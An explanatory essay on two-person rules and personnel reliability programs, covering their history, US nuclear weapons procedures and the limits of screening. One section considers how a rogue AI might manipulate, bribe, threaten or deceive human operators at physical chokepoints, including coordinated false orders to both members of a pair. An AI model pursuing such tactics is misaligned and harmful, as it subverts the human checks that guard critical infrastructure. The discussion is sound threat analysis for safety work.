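# Two-person rules and personnel reliability programs for critical human operators

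## What are two-person rules and reliability programs, and why might AI test them?

A two-person rule requires two authorised people for a critical act or for entry to a critical place, each able to notice and stop a wrong act by the other. Security staff also call it two-person control. A personnel reliability program screens people before they take up critical duties and observes them afterwards, to keep unreliable people out of those duties. Both are best known for their use with nuclear weapons. The US Defense Department applies a two-person rule to its warheads and runs a reliability program, usually called "the PRP", for the people who work near them. Banks, casinos and drug manufacturers use versions of the same safeguards to protect cash and controlled drugs.

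Two-person rules and reliability programs are meant to protect against insiders, people with authorised access who cause harm by choice, for pay, under threat or because someone has deceived them. Fences do little to stop a person who has a pass. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) reported that insiders had carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances were known. Hiring more guards does not necessarily help, since guards committed 41 percent of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites in one database the guide cites.

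### How the two safeguards divide the work

Short definitions of the two-person rule tend to leave out its most demanding requirement, that each person be able to recognize when the other does something wrong. The US Computer Emergency Readiness Team, a government cybersecurity office, defined the rule as requiring two people to take part in a task for it to succeed, and gave the example of two bank officials who both sign a large cashier's check. Pedersen (2017), in *Two-Person Control*, a history written for the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, found this definition unsatisfying because it does not explain what the second signature protects. An official who signs without checking meets the definition but adds no protection. In a no-lone zone, an area that nobody may occupy alone, the US Air Force requires each person to know the task well enough to detect an incorrect or unlawful act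 quickly, and to be certified under the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP).

Organisations enforce the rule through hardware, procedure or both. A safe with two locks and two keyholders enforces it through hardware, while a procedure such as forbidding clerks to enter the vault alone works only if the clerks obey it. Pedersen describes a software version by the computer scientists Potter, Bellovin and Nieh, in which a change to a computer system takes effect only if two administrators each make it separately. When the researchers asked test users to plant a hidden way into the system, the users chose different methods and places, so no two changes matched and the system caught them all. Two administrators who had agreed on the same change beforehand would have got through. Such an agreement between people whose job is to check each other is called collusion, and every two-person rule is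 vulnerable to it.

A reliability program lowers the chance that either member of the pair is a bad insider, while the two-person rule limits what such an insider can do alone if one gets in. Screening ranges from a call to a previous employer to a full investigation of a person's criminal, financial, social and mental health history. The US military's program for chemical weapons, for instance, requires emotional and mental stability, trustworthiness, physical competence and adequate training.

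Each safeguard covers a gap in the other. Two dishonest people can defeat a two-person rule, and screening makes such a pair less likely. Screening misses some people, but the two-person rule gives them a partner who can object. Bunn and Sagan give two examples. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie detector tests. Leonid Smirnov had been a trusted employee of a Russian nuclear facility for years when he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. They advise keeping measures against theft in place even where a manager believes that all the staff are trustworthy. Pedersen points out that screening also involves a regress, because somebody has to vet the people who do the vetting.

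### Four kinds of insider

Insiders act for different reasons, and the reason affects which safeguard can help.

- A self-motivated insider acts on a grievance or a belief. In 1982 Rodney Wilkinson, in league with the African National Congress, set off explosives on a reactor at South Africa's Koeberg nuclear plant, which had not yet begun to operate.
- A bribed insider acts for pay, like a guard who takes money to leave a door unlocked.
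- A coerced insider acts under threat. In 2004 thieves in Northern Ireland seized the families of two Northern Bank officials, who then let them into the vault.
- A deceived insider does not know that the act is wrong, like an operator who carries out a forged order.

Screening is most likely to work against people who are self-motivated or open to bribery, because an investigation may turn up a grudge, a criminal record or a large debt. But the evidence that such signs predict wrongdoing can be thin. Pedersen quotes a representative of the credit bureau TransUnion, who told Oregon legislators in 2010 that the company had no research showing a statistical link between a person's credit report and their likelihood of committing fraud.

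Screening does little to protect against coercion. Bunn and Sagan write that no background check or monitoring system can stop people from acting to protect their families. Pedersen noticed the same gap in the early banking documents, which list honesty, integrity, prudence and intelligence as requirements for employees but don't address whether a criminal could use an employee's family as leverage. An honest and devoted parent passes every test of character and is still vulnerable to this kind of threat. Screening also does little against deception, since a person of good character can believe a false order as readily as anyone else.

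The second person helps against all four, but only while the problem is confined to one member of the pair. The Northern Bank had designed its vault so that two officials had to work together to open it, so the thieves took both men's families, using police uniforms to get into the homes, and left with £26.5 million. (Prosecutors later charged one of the officials with joining the plot willingly, but the court acquitted him.) If the officials' account is right, the same gang coerced both men, and they had no corrupt agreement with each other. This is correlated compromise, in which both people fail through a shared cause, with or without an agreement between them.

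The 1983 robbery of the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport involved one willing insider and two coerced ones. Two guards each knew part of the vault's combination, so neither could open it alone. A colleague gave the robbers a key to the front door, details of the alarm and the identity of those two guards. The robbers threatened to kill both guards and took three tons of gold. Splitting the combination protected the vault from a lone thief on the staff, but not from robbers who could threaten both guards once an insider had identified them.

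### Where the rules came from

The two-person rule is about ninety years older than the first atomic bomb, though many people believe it began with nuclear weapons. Pedersen quotes a security researcher who traced it to the Cold War and to operators with separate keys for launching missiles.

In 1855 the South-Eastern Railway Company carried gold coins worth £12,000, nearly £1.2 million in 2016 money, from London towards Paris. The gold travelled in two safes, each with two locks that took different keys. For the rail journey to the port of Folkestone, the company kept one key in London and the other in Folkestone so that nobody could open a safe on the train. When officials weighed the boxes at Boulogne, one was about forty pounds lighter than it had been in London and the other two were slightly heavier. The Great Gold Robbery went unsolved for sixteen months, until a career criminal named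 Edward Ager confessed to take revenge on an accomplice. Ager had copies of both keys. William Tester, a contact inside the railway company, had helped him copy one, and an employee in Folkestone had kept the other in an unlocked cupboard. The theft therefore relied on one man's disloyalty and another's carelessness, not on any failure of the locks. Pedersen found no sign that anyone at the time thought the two-lock safes unusual, which suggests that they were already in ordinary use.

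Bankers then turned the practice into written advice, mainly because they feared lawsuits. After a burglar emptied a customer's safe-deposit box in Pittsburgh, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held in 1878 that the deposit company had failed to take ordinary care. A banking journal, discussing the case in 1889, supposed that ordinary care included prudence in choosing honest clerks. That is an early and very modest form of the reliability program. In September 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association complained that attendants were often handling both keys to a box, sometimes with the customer out of sight. Its suggestions included these:

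- never keep a key to a box after renting it out;
- never leave an open vault without an attendant;
- open and close the vault in the presence of two persons;
- have a second person check the hour set on a time lock;
- put a box back only in the presence of its renter.

By 1914, an Illinois deposit company could tell the courts that its regular practice was to use boxes that only the customer and the company together could open.

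The American military was late to apply the two-person rule to nuclear weapons. Fred Iklé, an analyst at RAND, then an Air Force think tank, later recalled that until 1957 the weapons had no safety locks, and that a single airman might have had access to one and could have set off an unauthorised detonation alone. By his account in *We Were Lucky After Hiroshima*, his study urged that two people always be in charge of critical controls and that the military install coded locks, and General Curtis LeMay then pushed the recommendations through. Iklé is describing his own influence, so the credit he claims needs some caution. But a memorandum from the period survives. *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958) proposed locks on the weapons themselves and wider use of sensors that would keep a warhead from firing outside an authorised use.

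The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), issued by President Kennedy on 6 June, often appears in histories of two-person control, though it did not create the rule. It committed the government to fitting coded locks, then called permissive links, to all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, for American and allied forces alike, at an estimated cost of about $23 million. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had listed four aims such a lock might serve: to protect a weapon from "an individual psychotic", to meet the legal and political requirements of American control, to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in battle, and to make a seized weapon useless. He judged that existing arrangements already met the first aim at least in part, and that fully achieving the last would require further development.

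The coded lock added to the protection provided by two people standing beside a weapon, because if a higher headquarters holds the number, the people in the field cannot arm the weapon even if they all agree to. Wiesner also noted that commanders could release the number to the American custodian on the spot, and control would then revert to what it had been before the lock.

### The question about AI

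Every adversary in this history was human. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), until robots become as dexterous and as common as people, a rogue AI (one that pursues its own goals against human wishes) would have to rely on people to act in the physical world, and in particular on human industry for its energy and hardware. Some of the people who run that industry work at human chokepoints, which are physical tasks that cannot proceed unless a person performs or permits them. For example, a technician may have to throw a switch by hand, or a guard may have to open a gate, and either can refuse.

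An AI that wanted the act done would then have to persuade somebody to do it willingly, or deceive, threaten or pay them. These methods produce four kinds of insider. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* mentions blackmail material and funds as possible means of influence, and describes a slower approach in which the system builds trust before manipulating. The manipulation might only nudge someone who is choosing between two actions. A two-person rule could miss this, because the partner might see only a colleague making an ordinary decision.

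The same work also notes that some people are harder to persuade than others, so each attempt risks leaking part of the AI's plan. A two-person rule should raise that risk, since the AI must either win over a second person or hide the act from someone trained to notice it. But the AI might be able to approach both people at once. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) raises the possibility that copies of a misaligned system could coordinate and share information much more effectively than groups of humans. If two workers each received a convincing version of the same false order, that would be a correlated compromise like that of the two officials in Belfast, but without a kidnapping.

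The question is whether two screened people, each watching the other, would still refuse to commit a harmful act if a capable AI tried to get one or both of them to do it. This question arises only where the work still needs people. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* says that a misaligned system could control factories, vehicles and electrical grids much more easily if they ran automatically than if they depended on human labour, and that far more of the world's infrastructure may be automated by the time such systems exist. Automating a task removes the person who could have refused to do it, along with any second person whose job was to watch.

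## How does two-person control of nuclear weapons work?

American nuclear forces call their version of the rule the two-person concept. It requires two people who both meet published conditions. Their duties depend on the setting. Technicians working on an open warhead watch each other's hands, while missile officers spend most of a shift guarding codes and sealed equipment. On a submarine, much of the crew takes part in a launch.

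### Who counts as a second person

Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), its general rules against accidents and unauthorised acts, a team consists of at least two people. Each of them must:

- hold a current certification under the reliability program;
- know the safety and security requirements of the task;
- be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised act promptly;
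- have completed training in nuclear safety and security;
- have an assignment to that particular task.

A person can lose certification at any time. The U.S. Department of Defense's manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) requires the certifying official (the commander or manager who judges a person's fitness for these duties) to keep observing people after admitting them, and allows the official to suspend them. If one member of a pair is suspended, the other counts as being alone under the two-person rule.

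For work on warheads, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive Safety* (2026) has a similar list. Each person must have technical knowledge of the task and must be positioned to detect a wrong act and respond to it.

Two-person control also requires each person to understand the work well enough to notice if the other makes a mistake or tries to do harm. If a technician connects a tester to the wrong point on a warhead, a trained colleague can see the mistake and stop the job, but a cook with a spotless record would see only a technician connecting a cable. This requirement seems to have entered the written rules fairly late. Pedersen did not find it in a 1979 report for a Navy weapons centre that listed a two-man rule among its safeguards, and he called its appearance in later Air Force instructions a major development.

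The U.S. Air Force prohibits some pairs even when each person seems qualified. Two people with only interim certification cannot form a team, and a guard who controls the entrance to a zone cannot team up with someone inside it. The Air Force also excludes anyone with access to Sigma 14, the Energy Department's category for information on how a weapon's protections might be bypassed. A partner therefore has to know enough to recognise a wrong act but must not have studied how to defeat the safeguards. Visitors who do not qualify may enter only if a two-person team escorts them.

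One of these restrictions bars interim-certified pilots from flying single-seat aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons. This implies that a fully certified pilot may fly one alone, which is a limit of the two-person rule.

The no-lone zone is the physical area where these conditions apply. The Air Force marks the zone at its inner entrances but forbids signs on the outside, presumably to avoid revealing where the weapons are. Anyone who notices that a lone person in the zone has had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon must report a violation, whether or not the person touched anything. This threshold is sensible because a successful saboteur might leave no trace.

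The rules allow some breaks in observation. A member of a larger group may use a lavatory inside the zone, out of the others' sight, if it gives no access to a weapon and the others know where the person is and why. One team member may also be briefly hidden behind equipment when constant observation would be unsafe or physically impossible. These exceptions may explain why the Air Force changed its stated aim. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) described the purpose as making sure that a lone individual "cannot" perform a wrong act. By 2022 the aim was to minimise and detect opportunities to do so, which is a more realistic description of what two people can achieve.

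### Assembling and dismantling a warhead

The United States assembles and takes apart its warheads at the Pantex plant in Texas, where contractors work under the Energy Department's rules. A two-person team must be in the area with a warhead unless a dual-lock system or another approved security system protects it.

The U.S. Department of Energy distinguishes two levels of watching. Under zone coverage, a team that meets the basic conditions is present in the area. Person-to-person coverage is stricter, and it applies when a mistake or a deliberate act could do the most damage, for example when conventional explosive is exposed or when certain electrical equipment is connected to the warhead. For a warhead with that kind of explosive, an assembly job runs roughly as follows:

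1. Person-to-person coverage begins when the technicians open the container that holds the explosive.
2. From then on, nobody may be alone within about six feet of the exposed assembly.
3. For each step, one person reads the written procedure aloud, the technicians carry it out, and somebody records that it is complete, always in that order.
4. Both members of the team watch every operation and check that it is authorised and correct. Each is responsible for the safety of the whole job.
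5. Coverage ends when the warhead has reached a state in which only special coded signals, or the physical conditions of actual use, could set it off.

The team takes a warhead apart by following the same sequence in reverse. During a pause, the team may step back from an assembly if nobody else is near it, but the members must stay where they can see anyone approach.

One of the two technicians may read aloud only if both can move away from the warhead during the reading. Otherwise, a third person must read. This is probably because someone who is reading cannot watch a colleague's hands, so two-person control would briefly lapse.

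The U.S. Department of Energy issued these rules on 5 August 2026 to replace its *Nuclear Explosive Safety* (2020), but their substance is not new. They keep the same definition of the two-person concept, that no lone individual should have unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive. Pedersen had already found both levels of coverage in an older departmental manual.

### A Minuteman launch crew

The Minuteman III, the American land-based intercontinental missile, is kept in underground silos. Crews monitor the missiles from separate underground launch control centres, several of which can reach the same missiles. Each centre has two certified officers on duty, one of whom commands the crew. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) apply in war and peace. A December 2024 amendment changed how units report violations.

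The two officers do not watch each other all the time, since one may sleep while the other works. Both must be awake and able to detect an unauthorised act when the risk rises. That includes any time when:

- the container of authenticators, the materials for checking that an order is genuine, is unlocked with the authenticators inside;
- a code may have leaked;
- the blast door is not secured;
- someone other than the crew is in the room, apart from a few senior commanders who meet extra conditions.

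During a routine shift, locked containers and numbered seals on the launch equipment provide most of the protection. A two-person team inspects them at every crew change. The second officer's attention becomes essential once somebody opens a container or breaks a seal.

When a launch order arrives, both officers must authenticate it, confirming that it comes from the authority it names, before they send any command to a missile. According to the reference entry *Two-man rule*, the launch then requires two keys set too far apart for one person to turn both within the short time allowed.

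A single crew cannot launch a missile immediately. A launch command from one launch control centre counts as one vote, and a second centre can concur by sending its own. The U.S. Air Force requires at least two centres to monitor each missile and to be able to send it an inhibit command, which blocks the launch. If only one vote arrives, a timer runs for at least 30 minutes to give the other crews time to notice the command and stop it. Any crew that sees signs of an unauthorised launch must start to inhibit it immediately.

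The phrase "one-vote timer" implies that a single vote could eventually take effect if no other crew cancelled it, so a launch would only be delayed if the second centre did not respond. The safeguard depends on somebody in another centre being awake, seeing the warning and judging it correctly. However, the person who could object is miles away from the crew that sent the command, so an intruder or a violent colleague in one centre could not easily reach both.

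The Air Force has also planned for a failure that leaves only one working centre. Technicians must normally remove that crew's ability to launch, either by clearing the launch codes from its equipment and leaving only the code for inhibiting a launch, or by locking the affected missiles in a safe position by hand. At higher levels of military readiness, commanders may order launch codes back into a lone centre, but only with two full crews inside. Both crews must authenticate an order, and at least two of the four officers must be awake. The second crew substitutes for the second centre, but this arrangement is weaker in one respect, because all four officers share a room and could be threatened together.

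### A ballistic-missile submarine

Submarines used a different method, at least in the 1980s. Pedersen summarises *Managing Nuclear Operations*, a 1987 study from the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington. At that time the missiles on American submarines had no coded locks. The Navy relied instead on the number of people who had to take part:

1. An officer announced to the entire crew that the submarine had received launch orders.
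2. Two teams of officers verified the order. Neither team included the captain, the weapons officers or the navigator.
3. Crew members with no part in the launch sequence, who held the launch keys, handed them to those who did have a part.
4. Those people used the keys to operate their switches in the required order.

This arrangement separates the people who check an order from those who carry it out, and both from those who hold the keys. The captain needs several others to launch, and any of them could refuse to verify the order or to surrender a key. According to the study, the chance of an accidental launch is therefore minimal.

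But requiring many people to take part in a submarine launch did not provide an outside check. Without coded locks, the crew had everything physically needed for a launch on board, and the people who had to agree all served under one captain and heard the same announcement. If they had all believed a false order, the lack of a code would not have stopped them. The description is almost forty years old, so it shows how a many-person rule can work rather than what submarine crews do today.

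### What hardware enforces and what only people enforce

The strongest hardware in this system is the coded lock, or permissive action link, which interrupts a warhead's arming circuits until someone enters the right code. The earliest versions were ordinary combination locks that took two separate codes. Later ones were electromechanical, and a two-person team entered the codes through a portable box attached to the weapon. If headquarters holds the code, the lock stops even two people working together from arming the warhead on their own.

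Engineers also had to stop one person from learning the whole code while setting it. Pedersen describes their solution for a five-digit lock, citing a 1973 Sandia report. One man set the first two digits and another set the last two, while both could see the middle digit, so neither learned the complete number. The Air Force applies the same idea to Minuteman missiles by prohibiting any individual, courier team or installation team from holding a combination of codes that would reveal what is needed to enable or launch a weapon.

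Other hardware is simpler. One approved way to store critical components is to put two padlocks on every entrance, make sure no one person can open both, and add motion detectors that report to a permanently staffed post elsewhere. The distance between launch keys and the 30-minute timer also work whether or not the officers are conscientious. A seal only shows afterwards that somebody has opened a panel, so the Air Force has people other than the installers store and account for the seals.

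Two-person control also depends on procedures, because locks cannot make a technician read a step aloud, make a partner pay attention or stop two officers from telling each other their halves of a code. Much of the hardware depends on people following procedures too. For example, two padlocks offer no more protection than one if both keyholders leave their keys in the same drawer.

Procedures are a weaker safeguard than engineered measures. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) lists eliminating a hazard as the preferred option. If that is impractical, designers should use engineered measures, preferably passive ones that work without any person or device having to act. They should use administrative measures, such as rules and checklists, only where engineering cannot do the job. This ranking is based on engineering judgement, not a count of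 failures, but the gold robbery of 1855 and the bankers' complaints of 1904 support it, since in both cases careless handling of keys made sound locks ineffective.

To allow for hardware failure, the Energy Department requires two independent measures against each credible path to an accidental detonation, so that one still works if the other fails. The Air Force applies a similar rule to people in one of its missile tests. Before it simulates a launch electronically, a two-person team that took no part in preparing the silo must inspect the work. A team checking its own work could repeat its mistakes, even if both members were honest.

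### The president's order

All of these safeguards apply after somebody has decided to use a nuclear weapon. In the United States, the president alone may make that decision. The president can consult the secretary of defense, senior officers or anyone else, but does not need their agreement. The two-person rule therefore governs only how the military carries out the president's order.

The U.S. Air Force must have measures to prevent the deliberate launch of a nuclear weapon unless a competent authority directs it. In safety design, the Air Force also treats targeting data from national command channels as valid on receipt. Commanders may depart from most safety rules in an emergency, but they may never use a weapon without a valid, authenticated order. These provisions make it very hard for a lone officer to start a nuclear war, but they do not stop a genuine order from a president who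 is ill, drunk or misinformed.

The main argument for leaving the decision to one person is speed. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so a president who wanted to respond before it landed would have only minutes. If the law required a second official's consent, an enemy might hope to prevent retaliation by killing or isolating that official. Sole authority also keeps the decision with an elected civilian. The case for sole authority is much weaker for a first strike, when no missiles are on their way and there is time to ask somebody else. Requiring consent only for a first strike would extend the two-person rule to the president's decision without weakening deterrence much.

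Major Harold Hering, a Vietnam veteran, asked about this gap in 1973 while training as a Minuteman launch officer at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. He wanted to know how he could tell that an order to launch his missiles had come from a sane president. The Air Force took him out of the training and later discharged him. It held that a launch officer did not need to know the answer, but Hering thought he needed to know because he would have to turn the key.

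His question was reasonable, and a second officer could not have answered it. Both members of a crew receive the same message and run the same check, which can confirm that the order is authentic but not that the person who gave it was sane. Military law does not oblige them to obey a plainly unlawful order, but in practice they would see a coded instruction without the reasons for it and have very little time to object.

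## How are people screened for nuclear weapons duty, and does it work?

Under the PRP, a commander decides whether each person is fit for nuclear weapons duty, using information from investigators, medical staff and colleagues. Commanders have used the program to remove tens of thousands of people for drug use, drinking, misconduct and emotional problems. It is much less clear whether they can identify the very few who would deliberately misuse a weapon.

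### One recruit's path through the PRP

The U.S. Department of Defense divides nuclear weapons duties into critical and controlled positions. An Air Force technician who replaces parts that wear out in warheads holds a critical position, because she has both access to a weapon and enough technical knowledge to tamper with it in a way that normal monitoring could miss. Missile crews, bomber pilots and the people who control launch codes also hold critical positions. A crane operator who lifts warheads, or a guard who protects them, holds a controlled position, which requires a lower level of security clearance. A cook on the same base needs no certification.

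Her screening has six parts:

1. Investigators look into her background. She needs to be eligible for a Top Secret clearance, normally on the strength of an investigation completed within the past five years. For a controlled position, Secret would be enough. Investigators repeat the work every five years, and automated record checks now cover some of the time in between.
2. A clinician reads her medical, dental and mental health records. If the records are inadequate, the clinician examines her and brings in a mental health specialist if there seems to be a reason to.
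3. The certifying official, who is usually her commander, reads her personnel file and any local information about her conduct.
4. She takes a drug test.
5. The commander interviews her in person, explains the standards and tells her that she must report problems of her own and of her colleagues.
6. If she also shows the potential to become technically competent, the commander certifies her in writing.

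The commander must judge whether she is dependable, alert and emotionally stable, with sound judgement, allegiance to the United States and a positive attitude towards nuclear weapons duty. Official guidelines cover nine areas, including debt, crime, drinking, mental health and misuse of computers. For each, they list what should worry a commander and what might excuse it. Unpaid bills count against her, for instance, but less if a medical emergency put her in debt and she is now repaying it. The department describes the result as an "overall common sense judgment".

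Only a few findings exclude her automatically: dealing in illegal drugs, ever having used a drug that can cause flashbacks, a severe substance use disorder, failure to complete treatment for an alcohol disorder, and loss of her security clearance. Another is the certifying official's loss of confidence in her reliability, so in effect a commander can exclude her without establishing any particular fault.

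After someone is certified for nuclear weapons duty, their commander must keep observing them for as long as they hold the job. The standards apply both on and off duty, according to *AF improves its personnel reliability program* (Colón-Francia and Fortner, 2014). Certified people must agree to let officials review their medical, police, employment and credit records, and must report anything about themselves or a certified colleague that might affect reliability. Their commander must also know about any prescribed medicine that could impair their work. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) also requires a drug test every calendar year.

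If a problem arises, the commander can suspend someone from nuclear duties for up to three months, and can extend the suspension in three-month steps to a total of one year. Suspected suicidal behaviour or an alcohol-related incident always leads to suspension.

Decertification is more serious. The commander has 15 working days to give her the reasons in writing, and a more senior official then has another 15 to review the decision. If that official approves the decertification, it goes on her permanent record. She can return only if the original problem no longer exists, the head of her military department approves and she passes the initial screening again. After an alcohol disorder, she must first complete intensive treatment, a year of aftercare and a psychological evaluation.

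The Department of Defense's 1993 directive, *Nuclear Weapon Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)*, stated that losing certification was neither a punishment nor grounds for discipline. But a technician who loses certification still loses the work she trained for, so she has a reason to hide a problem. Current rules reduce this pressure in at least one case. A victim of sexual assault can report it confidentially, and the clinician can then recommend a suspension without telling the commander what happened.

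Abrams (1991) noted in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* that the commander, not a physician or psychiatrist, made the final decision about a person's reliability. There is a good case for this arrangement, because commanders see technicians at work and can weigh a debt or a bad month against everything else about them. But commanders also have shifts to fill, and Abrams reported that those who were short of staff had sometimes used mentally unstable people for short-term duties.

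Paperwork and inspections can also distract units from judging whether their people are reliable. In 2014, after embarrassments including missile officers cheating on tests, the defense secretary ordered two reviews of the nuclear forces. *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, summarises their findings on reliability programs. The reviewers considered the programs too complex and burdensome, and found that frequent, intrusive inspections had left units more focused on preparing for inspectors than on making sure their people were reliable. The Air Force has since centralised some of the administration.

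### Where the Energy Department is stricter

The Energy Department runs its own Human Reliability Program, under Part 712 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, for people who work on warheads at its plants or have access to large quantities of weapons-grade material. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) calls the two programs closely related, but the Energy Department asks for more in several respects:

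- Everyone needs a Q clearance, roughly the equivalent of Top Secret, while the PRP accepts Secret for controlled positions.
- Everyone must qualify again each year, with a new supervisor's review, medical assessment and security review.
- Every candidate takes a written psychological test and has an interview about their mental health. The interview recurs every year and the test every third year.
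- Everyone takes random alcohol tests as well as random drug tests, at least once a year. The PRP requires drug tests but has no equivalent routine test for alcohol.

The Energy Department also lets people who lose their certification request a hearing, whereas under the PRP a more senior official reviews the case. But the PRP is stricter about hallucinogens. It excludes anyone who has ever used a drug that can cause flashbacks, while the Energy Department mainly excludes people who used a hallucinogen in the previous five years or have had a flashback from earlier use.

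Abrams had urged the Defense Department to have a physician examine every candidate, interview candidates about their emotional stability and use standardised psychological tests. The Energy Department's program now includes all three, while the PRP still relies on reviewing records unless something in them raises a question.

Screening varied even more widely among other nuclear powers when Abrams was writing. France gave its nuclear personnel a written psychological test and re-examined them twice a year, while Britain screened them only with the checks it used for all its armed forces. These differences do not show which country was better at finding dangerous people, because a stricter procedure is not necessarily more accurate.

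### How many people lose their certification

Abrams, a physician at Stanford University, collected the PRP's annual reports for 1975 to 1990. The number of certified people fell from 119,625 to 66,510 over that period, probably because the military had fewer weapons, kept them at fewer sites and needed fewer guards after automating some of its security. Annual decertifications fell faster, from 5,128 to 1,900. They were between 4 and 5 percent of everyone in the program until 1983, then dropped to about 3 percent.

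Over the sixteen years, commanders recorded 66,133 decertifications for these causes:

| Cause | Decertifications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 | 30% |
| Mental, physical or character traits | 13,413 | 20% |
| Court martial, civil conviction or contempt for the law | 10,660 | 16% |
| Poor attitude or motivation (1978–1989 only) | 10,132 | 15% |
| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 | 11% |
| Negligence | 5,146 | 8% |

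(Abrams prints a slightly higher total, 66,503, but both his causes and his yearly figures add up to 66,133.)

The military services still report certifications and decertifications by cause every year, but a simple comparison with the 1980s would be misleading. GAO notes that the Air Force has moved its security guards from the PRP to a separate program called Arming and Use of Force. That changes both the size and the makeup of the group the PRP covers.

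The 1990 total does not show how many unstable people were on duty, although Abrams argued that it implied an average of at least 1,900 in the nuclear forces at any one time. The 1,900 were people whom commanders had found and removed over the course of a year, and many of them had lost their certification for reasons such as negligence or a poor attitude. The number of unstable people whom nobody had noticed could have been much larger or much smaller.

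### Why the rate is not a measure of success

A decertification rate depends on how many people have problems, how hard commanders look for them and how strict the rules are. The fall after 1983 could mean that commanders had become lax, that initial screening had improved or that people were behaving better. Abrams considered all three and concluded that the main cause was the introduction of drug testing and a "zero tolerance" policy in 1981, which reduced drug use. If he is right, the rate fell because the safeguard was working. A rise could also have been a good sign if it had come from closer observation.

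The rate also does not show whether the people who lost their certification were dangerous. Suppose that ten of the 66,510 people certified in 1990 had been planning to misuse a weapon. There could have been 1,900 decertifications, a rate of 2.9 percent, whether commanders had found all ten or none of them. Choosing 1,900 people at random would have had about a one in four chance of including at least one of the ten.

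A proper test of screening would compare what happened after commanders removed people with what would have happened if those people had stayed, but leaving suspected saboteurs near a warhead would be too dangerous. Nobody has ever set off an American nuclear weapon without authority, but locks and the two-person rule have also protected the weapons, so it is unclear how much screening contributed.

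The deeper difficulty is that would-be saboteurs and spies are rare. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, illustrated the problem in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It imagined an agency that gives lie detector tests to 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. If examiners set the test to catch most spies, eight of the ten fail, but so do 1,598 of the 9,990 innocent employees, or 16 percent. The chance that a person who fails is actually a spy is then:

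(0.001 × 0.80) ÷ (0.001 × 0.80 + 0.999 × 0.16) ≈ 0.005

That is about one in 200. The agency would have to investigate 1,606 people to find eight spies, and two more would have passed. The examiners could make the test harder to fail, but they would then miss most of the spies:

| | Set to catch most spies | Set to spare the innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
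| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The Council concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate for agencies to rely on when screening employees. The PRP uses random polygraph examinations only for certain people in nuclear command and control, but any warning sign a commander might look for has the same problem, because sabotage is so rare. Debt, heavy drinking and divorce are all far more common, so almost no one who shows one of these signs is a saboteur. Combining signs helps only if together they predict sabotage well, and there have been too few cases to establish whether they do.

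### Warning signs that nobody passed on

The Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) depends on people to report problems in their colleagues that a commander cannot see, but at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State they did not always do so. About 1,000 people at the base were PRP-certified, and they handled some 1,700 nuclear weapons. Abrams describes four violent incidents in twelve months that involved certified people connected with the base.

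In January 1989 Patrick Jelly, an 18-year-old Marine, killed himself while on guard in a tower at the weapons facility. For weeks he had talked about suicide, injured himself and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam. If anyone had reported this, he would have lost his certification. A year later Shyam Drizpaul, who helped operate a submarine's missile systems, shot and killed two crewmates and a pawnshop clerk before killing himself, according to the official account, which his family's lawyer disputed. Navy investigators learned that he was known to drink heavily, carry an unregistered handgun and claim to be a trained assassin, but none of this had reached his superiors.

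Tommy Metcalf, another missile technician, suffocated an elderly couple in July 1989, and the Navy's review of his records reportedly found nothing wrong with his screening. His case is more troubling in one way, because better reporting would not have helped if there was nothing to report. None of the Bangor incidents involved an attempt to misuse a nuclear weapon.

Bunn and Sagan explain why even obvious signs may go unreported. Their main example is Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist who killed thirteen people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. He had defended suicide bombing to colleagues and superiors for years, yet all his official evaluations were positive. Removing an officer was slow and troublesome, and the Army needed psychiatrists. The Army kept detailed notes about his behaviour only locally and destroyed them when he moved to a new post. His colleagues knew he would soon transfer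 and become someone else's problem, which soldiers call being "packaged for export". Some also feared that disciplining a Muslim officer for his opinions would look like discrimination. Two counterterrorism offices each thought the other was watching his emails.

In a similar case in the civilian nuclear industry, Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008. He could move around them unescorted, except in their most sensitive areas. He called non-Muslim coworkers "infidels" and warned fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. The rules required workers to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of those union members did. Yemeni authorities arrested him in 2010 over alleged links to al-Qaeda.

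Bunn and Sagan cite a study of people who had sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure, in which 97 percent had worried a supervisor or coworker beforehand. This is good evidence that organisations ignore warnings but weak evidence that the warnings predict sabotage, because the researchers looked only at known saboteurs. They did not count the employees who caused the same worry but committed no sabotage, and there may have been thousands of them.

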